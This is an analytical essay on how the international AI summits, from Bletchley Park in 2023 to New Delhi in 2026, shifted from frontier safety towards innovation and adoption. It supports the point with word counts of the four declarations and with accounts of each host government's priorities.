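# Why the AI summits moved from frontier safety to innovation and impact

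## The four summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The AI summits are international meetings of government leaders, AI companies and researchers. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India held the next three, the last in February 2026. The first summit was about the dangers of the most powerful AI systems. By the fourth, the host's main subject was how to spread the use of AI and share its benefits.

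The series has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. A government offers to host the next summit, then chooses its name, guests and programme. Switzerland's offer is typical. According to the Swiss government's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), the Federal Council, the country's cabinet, expressed its intention to host and told two departments to start preparing with India, which was organising the preceding summit.

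Each summit produces a declaration that the participating governments endorse. The English version of the Paris text is titled a "statement", but it is the same kind of document. The declarations are not binding, no parliament ratifies them, and no court or inspector checks whether governments follow them. A government therefore gives up little by endorsing one, and the next host is free to drop commitments made at the previous summit.

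| Dates | Host and official name | Attendance | Main text | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom: AI Safety Summit | About 150 people | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom: AI Seoul Summit | Leaders by video link; at least 28 countries at the ministers' session | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU |
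| | | | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair: AI Action Summit | Over 1,000 people | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| 16–21 February 2026 | India: AI Impact Summit | About 300,000 people, open to the public | New Delhi Declaration | 90 countries, the EU and one UN agency |

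### Bletchley Park, November 2023

A House of Lords committee proposed a global AI summit in London as early as 2018, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation. The committee was concerned with the ethics of everyday AI and thought that talk of superintelligent machines distracted from more mundane problems. Others were already more alarmed. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about that possibility. Such a danger is usually called an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its own future. After the chatbot ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the British government began to doubt that its light-touch approach to AI was enough,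 and the Bletchley Park summit was part of its response.

The official subject was "frontier AI". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It also includes narrower systems with comparably harmful capabilities. Because the definition is relative, a model at the frontier in 2023 was far behind it by 2026. Frontier safety means preventing severe harm from such models, whether because someone uses them to build a weapon or mount a cyberattack, or because people lose control of them. It covers more than existential risk, since a catastrophe can fall far short of extinction. The signatories wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and did not use the word "existential".

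The meeting was small, with about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They spent the first day discussing the risks and who should deal with them. Every country that attended, including the United States and China, agreed to the declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

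On the second day, a smaller group met. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names the leaders of ten countries and the EU, together with companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. China was not among them. The group agreed on a plan for governments to help test new models before companies release them.

Two products of the Bletchley summit outlasted it: the British AI Safety Institute and a scientific report on the risks of frontier AI. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their dangers. The British government presented its institute as the first in the world, and several other countries later set up their own. It also asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the scientific report, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

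The participants also discussed stronger measures but put them off. Several said that companies' voluntary promises would eventually need a basis in law. Some suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, at least for models above a certain level of capability. The chair recorded an agreement to return to these ideas at the summits in South Korea and France.

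### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit. Its documents are easy to confuse because two groups of governments adopted separate texts. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces both.

On 21 May President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a video meeting of leaders, who adopted the Seoul Declaration. Only ten countries and the EU endorsed it, the same governments that had met the companies on the second day at Bletchley. In an annex they said they aimed to build an international network for the science of AI safety. They also added innovation and inclusivity to safety as goals of the summits, so the agenda had begun to widen well before Paris.

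On 22 May ministers from a larger group met in person and adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which 27 countries and the EU endorsed. China took part in the discussions but did not sign. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list of signatories, while Mexico and New Zealand were added.

The Seoul summit's most specific results concerned risk thresholds, which are levels of danger or capability at which a developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards or stop. For example, a company might set a threshold at the point where a model could give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon.

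Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists them: they included the leading American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China. The full text, which the document archive AGORA keeps as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out a sequence of steps:

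- Each company assesses the risks of its frontier models, including before release.
- It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them.
- It explains how it will keep risks below those thresholds, and what it will do if a model reaches one.
- If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

Each company was to publish a safety framework describing all this before the summit in France. The last step is a strong promise as written, but the companies set their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and reserved the right to change their approach if they explained why. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, bringing the number of companies to twenty.

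Many of the companies had done what they promised by the Paris summit, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A year later, several still had not published a framework, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

The ministers made a parallel promise to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They singled out models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first agreement between countries to develop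 shared thresholds, but the ministers themselves stated only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. The statement that governments issued in Paris nine months later included no thresholds.

### Paris, February 2025

France replaced "safety" in the name with "action" and made the event much larger. CSIS puts attendance at more than 1,000 people from more than 100 countries, with roughly 100 side events over about ten days. Several side events covered frontier risks, but the leaders' speeches were mostly about innovation and investment.

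The official list in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) is dated 11 February 2025 and has 60 signatories: 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. (CSIS counts 61.) China signed, but the United States and Britain, which both attended, refused for different reasons, and their refusals dominated the news coverage. Four other countries on the Bletchley list, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, are also missing from the Paris list.

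The main diplomatic result was a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", projects that serve a public purpose and help close the digital divide. Its nine founding countries included France, India, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria. The signatories also backed an observatory on AI's energy use at the International Energy Agency and a network of observatories on AI and jobs. France probably gained more from the commitments its government announced to invest over €109 billion in AI over the following years. Within days of the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

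### New Delhi, February 2026

India's summit was the first in the Global South and the first to admit the public in large numbers. Delegates came from more than 100 countries, including over 20 heads of state, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary by participants from the American think tank, puts total attendance at 300,000 and describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference. A figure of 600,000 also circulates. Neither figure is comparable with Bletchley's 150, since both include exhibition visitors as well as people who took part in negotiations.

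Published counts of the declaration's endorsers also differ, mainly because governments kept joining after the summit closed. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported 88 when the event ended. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89, and The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 91 on 24 February, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined. The fullest official list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), adds Colombia for a total of 92, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list is undated, but the extra name suggests it is later than 24 February.

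The United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did China and Russia. Of the 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi text. The summits' change of course therefore can't be explained by the original signatories leaving, although Britain and the United States had changed leaders in between. The lists of signatories don't show whether the addition of more than sixty other countries changed what the group could agree on.

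In the declaration, governments took note of or recognised several voluntary projects: a charter on wider access to AI resources, a collection of AI uses that other countries could copy, and a shared store of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. Companies made two new promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* describes the first as a promise to produce evidence about how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity. The second was to improve the testing of models in different languages and cultural settings. Neither includes anything like the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. India also announced pledges of more than $250 billion for infrastructure, as France had announced an investment figure a year earlier.

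Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* by the Swiss Federal Office of Communications. Swissinfo (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the sixth in 2028.

The New Delhi declaration, issued 27 months after the Bletchley Park declaration about catastrophic harm, does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". This change in what the summits discussed and declared can be called "agenda drift", if the term implies no judgement of it. It raises two questions: what caused it, and whether it was a loss. Several causes are possible, because four governments with different interests set the agendas while AI and world politics were both changing quickly.

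## How much the declarations changed, measured by their words

Counting words in the summit declarations is a simple way to measure how much the summits changed and when. The declarations are short and public, governments wrote them for the same purpose, and anyone with a text editor can repeat the count.

### The count

The count uses one main text per summit: the Bletchley Declaration from the UK government, the leaders' text in the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the Paris Statement from the Canadian Prime Minister's website (2025), and the New Delhi Declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs. It leaves out titles, section headings, paragraph numbers and the lists of signatories at the end.

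The counts group words by stem, or beginning. An asterisk stands for any ending, so safe* covers "safe", "safety" and "safeguards". A hyphenated word counts as one word, but the stem can also come after a hyphen, so "pro-innovation" counts under innovat*. "Cybersecurity" has no hyphen, so it does not count under secur*.

Because the texts differ in length, raw counts can mislead. The rate per 1,000 words corrects for this:

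rate = 1,000 × occurrences ÷ words in the text

In the Bletchley Declaration, for example, risk* occurs 18 times in 1,135 words, a rate of 15.9 per 1,000 words. The table gives the number of occurrences, with the rate in brackets.

| Stem | Bletchley Park, 2023 (1,135 words) | Seoul, 2024 (682 words) | Paris, 2025 (796 words) | New Delhi, 2026 (891 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe* | 15 (13.2) | 13 (19.1) | 6 (7.5) | 0 |
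| risk* | 18 (15.9) | 4 (5.9) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| frontier | 8 (7.0) | 2 (2.9) | 0 | 0 |
| catastroph* | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| secur* | 1 (0.9) | 2 (2.9) | 2 (2.5) | 3 (3.4) |
| innovat* | 2 (1.8) | 5 (7.3) | 3 (3.8) | 4 (4.5) |
| inclus* | 6 (5.3) | 5 (7.3) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| open* | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 4 (5.0) | 1 (1.1) |
| develop* | 10 (8.8) | 10 (14.7) | 9 (11.3) | 14 (15.7) |
| voluntar* | 0 | 0 | 1 (1.3) | 10 (11.2) |

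These texts are so short that one word changes the rate by about one per 1,000, so small differences mean little. The figures can also depend on which copy is used. The Élysée's copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has "SDGs" where the Canadian page spells out "Sustainable Development Goals", which lowers the Paris figure for develop* from 9 to 8.

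The clearest result is the decline of risk*, from 15.9 per 1,000 words at Bletchley Park to 5.9 at Seoul, 1.3 in Paris and zero in New Delhi. "Frontier" no longer appears from Paris onward. The only risks left in the Paris Statement, issued in February 2025, are those "to information integrity", which roughly means disinformation. Its main text does not mention the severe harms that were the subject of the first summit. The New Delhi declaration also lacks the general safety vocabulary that remained in Paris.

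The rate of the stem safe* rose at Seoul, even without counting the one occurrence of "safeguards". Five of the thirteen occurrences there are in the phrases "safety, innovation and inclusivity" or "safe, innovative and inclusive", which join safety to the leaders' two new goals. The stems innovat* and inclus* appear nowhere else in the text. In Paris, safe* fell to six occurrences, two of them in a sentence thanking the earlier summits.

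In the declarations, "innovation" is a poor label for what replaced safety, since the stem innovat* was most frequent at Seoul. "Adoption" is more distinctive of the New Delhi text, where adopt* occurs seven times, six of them about people or countries taking up AI. The three earlier texts contain it only twice, both times about UN General Assembly decisions.

Most of the fourteen occurrences of develop* in the New Delhi text are about building AI systems, training workers or doing research, so its rise does not show a turn towards poorer countries. Only two, "economic and social development" and "developmental aspirations", concern development in the broader sense. The Bletchley Declaration has five of that kind, including "developing countries", which does not appear in the New Delhi text.

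The New Delhi text also dropped words that have little to do with frontier safety. The stem inclus* fell from four occurrences to none. "Human rights" also disappeared, after occurring three times in the Bletchley text, once in Seoul's and three times in Paris's. An explanation that covers only why safety language disappeared is therefore incomplete.

The result for Seoul depends on which document is counted. The ministers' statement, on the website of Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, has 22 occurrences of risk* and 13 of "frontier" in about 1,770 words, or 12.4 and 7.3 per 1,000 words. Those rates are not far from Bletchley's 15.9 and 7.0. Measured by the Seoul leaders' declaration, the language of frontier risk declined steadily from the first summit on, whereas measured by the ministers' statement, it remained almost as common until May 2024 and then fell sharply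 in the nine months before Paris. Any explanation that relies on dates has to account for this difference.

### Two published claims

*India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a reference page by the Indian technology policy specialist Sunil Abraham, has a similar table with far larger figures for the first two summits.

| Words | Source of figures | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
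| Safety, safe | Abraham's page | 82 | 38 | 6 | 0 |
| | Single text | 15 | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Risk, risks | Abraham's page | 57 | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| | Single text | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Frontier | Abraham's page | 44 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| | Single text | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Sunil Abraham describes his material only as "major outcome documents". He appears to have pooled several documents each for Bletchley Park and Seoul but used one each for Paris and New Delhi, where his counts for these words exactly match the single texts. The UK government's summary of the Bletchley meeting contains "frontier" more than thirty times, which, added to the 8 occurrences in the declaration, comes close to his count of 44.

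It is harder to tell which documents he counted for Seoul. The leaders' declaration and the ministers' statement together contain risk* 26 times and "frontier" 15 times, which matches his figures exactly. But they also contain "rights" five times, and he records it once, so the match may be a coincidence. His page lists a different set of Seoul documents (the leaders' declaration, its annex and the companies' safety commitments), and he may have counted those instead.

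The uneven pooling exaggerates the decline. In his table, "safety" and "safe" fall by 93 percent between Bletchley Park and Paris. In the single texts, the number of occurrences falls by 60 percent and the rate per 1,000 words by 43 percent. His table also shows a fall of more than half between Bletchley Park and Seoul, although the rate in the leaders' text rose. He does not correct for length. Both counts decline overall and end at zero.

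He also makes a small error in counting no words that begin with "open" in the New Delhi declaration, which contains the phrase "Open-source AI applications". Elsewhere on the page he says the declaration explicitly embraces open AI resources. That conflicts with his count and overstates the text, in which governments recommend such applications only "where appropriate".

The other claim is more accurate. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), wrote that the New Delhi Declaration does not use "risk" or "safety" at all, which the official text confirms. It also lacks "safe", "safeguard" and "risk-based". The most obvious substitutes, "harm", "threat", "danger" and "misuse", are missing too, so the drafters didn't simply express the same concern in other words.

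However, Bologa slightly misquotes the declaration. In the CEPA article, governments note that "potential security aspects remain important". In the official sentence, "deepening our understanding" of those aspects remains important, which is a weaker statement.

### What the counts miss

A count treats each word separately and so gives little sign of one word taking the place of another. In New Delhi, "security" took over part of the role of "safety". The two ideas overlap, but security usually means protection against deliberate attack, while safety also covers accidents and systems that behave in ways nobody intended. The Seoul and Paris texts both contain the formula "safe, secure and trustworthy". The New Delhi drafters wrote "secure, trustworthy and robust". The figures for secur* barely register this, since they rise only from 2 to 3. (Bletchley's single occurrence is about food security.)

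Two similar sentences show the change. At Bletchley Park the governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of what to do about them, was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later sentence refers to security aspects instead of risks and calls the task important instead of especially urgent, though its drafters may not have been working from the earlier one.

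The names of the summit's working groups suggest that the drafters chose the declaration's words deliberately. According to Sunil Abraham, India organised the preparations into seven groups, including "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment". The corresponding sections of the declaration are headed "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". The drafters changed one word in each name, and the words they dropped are also missing from the body of the text. Replacing "inclusion" may have changed little of substance, because the declaration contains access* seven times, mostly about giving more people and countries the use of AI. "Security", however, is a narrower term than "safety".

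These changes came before the final negotiations. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft for EU delegations dated 10 February, contains neither "risk" nor "safety" and is nearly identical to the text governments adopted on 19 February. An earlier draft may have contained both words.

The verbs changed as well. The Bletchley Declaration uses "resolve" four times, for example when the governments resolve to "intensify and sustain our cooperation" on frontier risks. None of the three later texts in the table uses the verb, although the ministers at Seoul used it once, about future scientific reports on AI risk. In New Delhi the governments "take note" six times, mostly of voluntary projects. Diplomats use this phrase to acknowledge a document without approving or rejecting it.

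A draft of the Paris text shows how such a change can happen late. In the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), dated three days before the summit opened, the participants "have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". The final version keeps the same sentences about safety, but in it the participants only "take notes of efforts and discussions" in other international bodies.

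The count of voluntar* rose from 0 in the Bletchley Declaration to 10 in the New Delhi text, although the Bletchley Declaration was just as non-binding and its drafters simply did not say so. The count is also high because the New Delhi text is largely a list of projects, and its drafters called almost every one voluntary. The increase does show that governments took much more trouble to rule out any appearance of obligation.

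### Why not use a more advanced method?

Two common ways to analyse more than single words are topic modelling and labelling concepts by hand. A topic model groups passages on similar subjects without a list of words chosen in advance. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) used both methods. It applied a topic model called BERTopic to 13 documents from bodies such as the EU, the OECD and UNESCO. The model found clusters of related sentences and described each by its typical words, and two members of the team then named the clusters. A legal researcher also labelled the concepts in six of the documents by hand.

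Golpayegani and colleagues found that the EU documents shifted from ethical principles towards compliance and enforcement, a change that counting one or two words could easily have missed. The method might also show that "access" and "affordability" in New Delhi continue the subject of "inclusive" AI at Bletchley Park.

A semantic network maps which words occur near one another. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, built such networks from AI policy texts of the EU, the United States and China. They looked at words that occurred within a span of 15 words and mostly kept the pairs that did so more often than chance would predict. This let them compare what "safety" meant in each place:

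- In the EU texts, the word most closely associated with it was "health", as in the regulation of consumer products.
- In the American texts it was "robustness", an engineering term for a system that keeps working under difficult conditions.
- In the Chinese texts it was "stability".

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the substitution noticeable in the English text of the New Delhi Declaration could disappear in a Chinese translation.

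The four declarations contain too little text for either method. They total about 3,500 words and roughly a hundred sentences, while the 13 documents that Golpayegani and colleagues studied include the EU's AI Act, which alone is many times longer. A topic model would have only about 25 sentences per summit to sort, and a small change in its settings could produce different topics.

A network would be least reliable for rare words. "Catastrophic" occurs only once across the four texts, so any other word that occurs once and happens to appear near it would seem perfectly associated with it. A word that doesn't occur at all, like "safety" in the New Delhi declaration, has no neighbours to analyse. With so little text, it is better to count a few words and read the sentences around them.

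### A declaration is not the whole summit

A declaration is a poor record of a summit, and no method of text analysis can fix that. Governments adopt it by consensus, so it tends towards whatever the least willing signatory can accept. A word may disappear because one powerful government objects, even if most others would have kept it. Before the Paris summit, for example, the United States reportedly insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Having more signatories makes such objections more likely but does not alone determine the wording. At Seoul, the larger group of governments endorsed the text with more about risk.

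The New Delhi summit included work on safety that the declaration does not reflect. India, Brazil and Japan chaired the Safe and Trusted AI working group, which met in Chennai in December 2025, two months before the summit. Sunil Abraham reports that a public conference on AI safety, risk mitigation and governance took place alongside the meeting.

India's government did use the words "risk" and "safety" elsewhere. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, wrote a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of the scientific report that began at Bletchley Park, published in the same month as the summit. He called safety and security "critical priorities" and described global frameworks for managing risk as "still immature". He also drew attention to thresholds for dangerous capabilities and to "if-then" safety commitments, much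 like those that companies made at Seoul. The absence of "risk" and "safety" from the declaration is therefore good evidence of what 90 countries were willing to sign together, but much weaker evidence of what the host government thought about the dangers.

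## The explanation from the hosts' own priorities

The simplest explanation is that the subject changed because the host did. A government that puts money and prestige into a summit wants to be known for something, and with a rotating host and no permanent secretariat, nothing obliges it to continue its predecessor's work. On this view, Britain wanted to lead on AI safety and later hosts had other priorities, so the agenda could change without anyone deciding that the summits should give up on catastrophic risk.

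Researchers who want to reform the series start from the same weakness. The Oxford Martin School's 2025 policy memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, described the series as an "improvised sequence of summits" that needed a more formal structure. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, urged governments to agree on a clear scope and a more transparent way of choosing hosts. A year later, the Oxford Martin School still found "host-driven agendas" and an "ad hoc secretariat". Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded after the Paris summit that the host's commitment, resources and priorities determine whether a summit succeeds and how far its guests support it.

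Switzerland's preparations show how much freedom a host has to shape a summit. Months after the New Delhi summit, Swiss officials said the format, date and scope of the 2027 summit were still open, according to *Collective Stewardship*, the Global Network Initiative's account of a meeting with them.

### How a host sets the agenda

A host can shape a summit at five points:

1. It chooses the name, from which guests can guess what kind of event to expect.
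2. It divides the programme into tracks or working groups, usually months ahead. Officials and experts then prepare projects for each track. A subject without a track has nobody preparing anything on it.
3. It draws up the guest list. For the leaders' session in Seoul, the organisers invited the G7 countries, Singapore, Australia and the heads of several international organisations, but not China, according to The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024). France invited 90 countries.
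4. It coordinates the declaration, and so has the best chance of writing the first draft.
5. It times announcements for the event. During the Seoul summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Samsung and other companies announced a Seoul AI Business Pledge at a side event, promising to help everyone in the world benefit equally from AI, as The Korea Times (2024) reported.

Drafting is probably the host's most direct influence on a declaration's wording. The host can leave a subject out of the draft on its own, but a guest who wants to restore it needs all the others to agree, because governments adopt the text by consensus.

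This step is hard to observe because governments seldom publish early drafts, but part of it was visible at the Seoul summit. The day before the leaders met, Wang Yun-jong, a South Korean national security official, told reporters that their agreement would probably name safety, innovation and inclusivity as three vital ingredients. The leaders' declaration from the AI Seoul Summit (2024) described those three as "inter-related goals". The leaders met for only a single video session, so officials must have settled on the three goals beforehand.

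### Britain and South Korea

If hosts choose a summit's subject to suit themselves, the host of the first summit should have done so too. Britain seems to have done so, judging by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech to technology companies in June 2023. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said he wanted Britain to be both the intellectual home and the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

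Most of the speech was a pitch to investors and founders. Sunak called economic growth one of his five priorities and promised to make Britain the best country in the world in which to start a technology company. He included safety in the pitch, saying that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". He pointed to £100 million for a safety taskforce and a promise from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to give it early or priority access to their models.

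None of this shows that Sunak was insincere about the danger, and he also cited warnings from AI pioneers. But Britain had chosen the part of AI policy in which it thought it could lead, so the Bletchley agenda was not a neutral starting point from which later hosts departed.

South Korea made the first change, dropping "safety" from the summit's title and adding innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. Wang said participants would discuss AI's risks "in a balanced manner" alongside its positive aspects and what it could contribute to humanity.

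The wider agenda resembled a project that President Yoon Suk Yeol had already begun. In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Yoon recalled that he had called for new digital norms at the UN General Assembly, New York University and the Sorbonne. In September 2023, two months before Bletchley, his government had published a Digital Bill of Rights with five principles: freedom, fairness, safety, innovation and solidarity. Two of the three Seoul goals, safety and innovation, are on that list, and the third, inclusivity, is close to solidarity.

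His office then presented the broader agenda as a Korean achievement. According to Asia Business Daily, the office stressed that heads of state had reached an agreement for the first time and that the agenda had grown from safety alone to all three goals.

TechInformed, a technology news site, suggested that the organisers may have changed the title to avoid confusion with the AI Summit, an existing event at London Tech Week. That could explain why they added "Seoul", but not why they removed "Safety", since "AI Safety Summit" was already distinct. It also could not explain the two new goals.

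Britain co-hosted the summit and shared its broader agenda. Sunak and Yoon published a joint article beforehand that named innovation, safety and inclusivity as the summit's priorities. Yoon still supported safety work. He announced plans for a Korean AI safety institute in the same remarks, and the summit also produced the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments. South Korea's interests explain why the agenda grew to include innovation and inclusivity, but not why later summits moved away from safety.

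### France

France offers the best evidence for this explanation, because the plan for its summit was published eleven months beforehand. In September 2023 the government appointed the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a group of fifteen experts co-chaired by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive with a doctorate in AI. Its report, *AI* (2024), came out in March 2024.

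The commissioners asked "Should we be afraid of AI?" and answered no, though they advised vigilance. They wrote that no AI could yet surpass human intelligence in all tasks, let alone threaten humanity's existence. They argued that such prospects were "still hypothetical and may never materialize", so France could not base its whole approach on them. They also doubted that generative AI made biological or chemical weapons any easier to produce than an online search did, citing a 2024 RAND Corporation study.

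They were more worried about concentrated power. They wrote that if a few countries, companies and individuals controlled the most advanced systems, France would need a determined response through competition and industrial policy, the latter meaning state support for chosen industries. They also favoured open models, which anyone can download and modify, because they help new companies enter the market. They conceded that open models make disinformation cheaper to produce, but argued that models with this capability were already widely available, and saw no significant extra risk compared with closed models.

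This diagnosis leads to a different policy from Bletchley's. If the main danger is that only a few companies can build very capable models, governments should help more people to build them. Governments have reason to watch those few companies, and perhaps to restrict access, if the main danger is misuse or loss of control.

The commission also made proposals for the summit France was about to host. The most ambitious was a World AI Organization, alongside four other "directions" for international cooperation. These proposals correspond closely to the five tracks of the Paris summit listed in *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025).

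| Commission's proposal, March 2024 | Paris track, February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Found a World AI Organization | Global AI governance |
| Put AI to work for the common good | Public interest AI |
| Foster innovation and an open ecosystem | Innovation and culture |
| Prepare the future of work | Future of work |
| Promote safe and secure AI systems | Trust in AI |

The commissioners wrote that talk of existential risk had prevailed at Britain's Bletchley summit, while France had recognised the risks but also emphasised the benefits. They thought France's position could help countries converge.

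President Emmanuel Macron then made Bouverot his special envoy for the summit, which put one of the report's two chairs in charge of carrying out its international chapter. On 26 March 2024 she told a parliamentary committee that hosting the summit could be an opportunity for a French diplomatic initiative on global AI governance (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). She also described that autumn's meetings of French-speaking countries as an important stage in the preparations and stressed the need to train language models in French.

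### Bouverot's interview of July 2024

Bouverot gave her fullest explanation of the change on 19 July 2024, in a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024). The host, Tammy Haddad, asked whether France had renamed the summit to reach people who felt left out of AI. Bouverot replied that safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so to "prevent people from being on the front foot". She also said the organisers chose "action" because, after two summits, they wanted to show that they were "not just meeting to meet".

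When asked for her top goal, she said "deliverables" and turned first to public interest AI, which she later called the main deliverable. She used the term to mean helping countries in Africa, Latin America, South-East Asia and parts of Europe get computing power, data and practical training.

She also questioned whether the technical subjects of the first two summits could interest the public. She asked what discussing frontier models or red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) would "mean for citizens around the world." She would rather talk about detecting cancer, changing education and dealing with climate change.

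Bouverot wanted to move from voluntary commitments on testing towards technical standards, with companies publishing how they measure up to them. She said that there should not be "any further voluntary commitments" and that the summit should take stock of the existing ones. When Haddad objected that nobody checks such promises, she agreed that this was a weakness. She also wanted to continue the testing track through the network of safety institutes. Her approach would in principle have been stricter than another round of promises, but the Paris Statement contained neither new promises about frontier models nor standards for them.

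The date of the interview matters because Bouverot gave it more than three months before the American election, when, as she said, nobody yet knew who would win. Her position was also public, and a week after the interview Axios' *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert* (2024) put it in a headline.

She was blunter by February 2025. The Paris agenda did not mention the possibility of an AI system escaping human control, and shortly before the summit she explained that "there's no evidence of that risk today." She described the period of the Bletchley summit as "a bit of a science fiction moment".

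Bouverot did not dismiss AI risk in general. Milmo (2025) reported in *'Engine of inequality': delegates discuss AI's global impact at Paris summit* that she opened the summit by warning about AI's effect on the environment. In an article published three days after the summit closed, Bouverot (2025) even listed "a loss of control" among the concerns that AI raises, alongside concentrations of power. Mentioning loss of control falls well short of accepting the danger as real, but it suggests that she objected more to making that danger the centre of a summit than to hearing it mentioned.

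An outside observer read French policy in a similar way within days of the podcast. Pouget (2024) wrote *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, a commentary published on 24 July 2024, for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He argued that France had given frontier risks a lower priority to promote its own vision of openness and innovation. He thought this vision was at least partly meant to counter the "securitization" of AI by the United States and Britain, that is, the presentation of AI as a security threat to justify exceptional measures.

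Pouget gave the example of an American executive order that France feared. It required providers of computing power to tell the US government when foreigners trained powerful models on their machines. The stated reason was safety, but the French commissioners saw an attempt to slow foreign AI development, assist economic espionage and reinforce American dominance.

He slightly overstated his case when he said the commission largely dismissed the risks as hype, since it also wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems and detect new dangers early. But he also saw a weakness in the French plan. France would have to convince other countries that it was not simply protecting its own would-be AI champions, and denying risks it had acknowledged in international declarations could antagonise its allies.

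### India

India could promote its priorities before hosting its own summit, because it co-chaired the one in Paris. In his opening speech there, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said governance was "not just about managing risks and rivalries" but also about promoting innovation and using it for the global good. According to Ray, India's budget that year included about $230 million for the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme to build national AI capacity.

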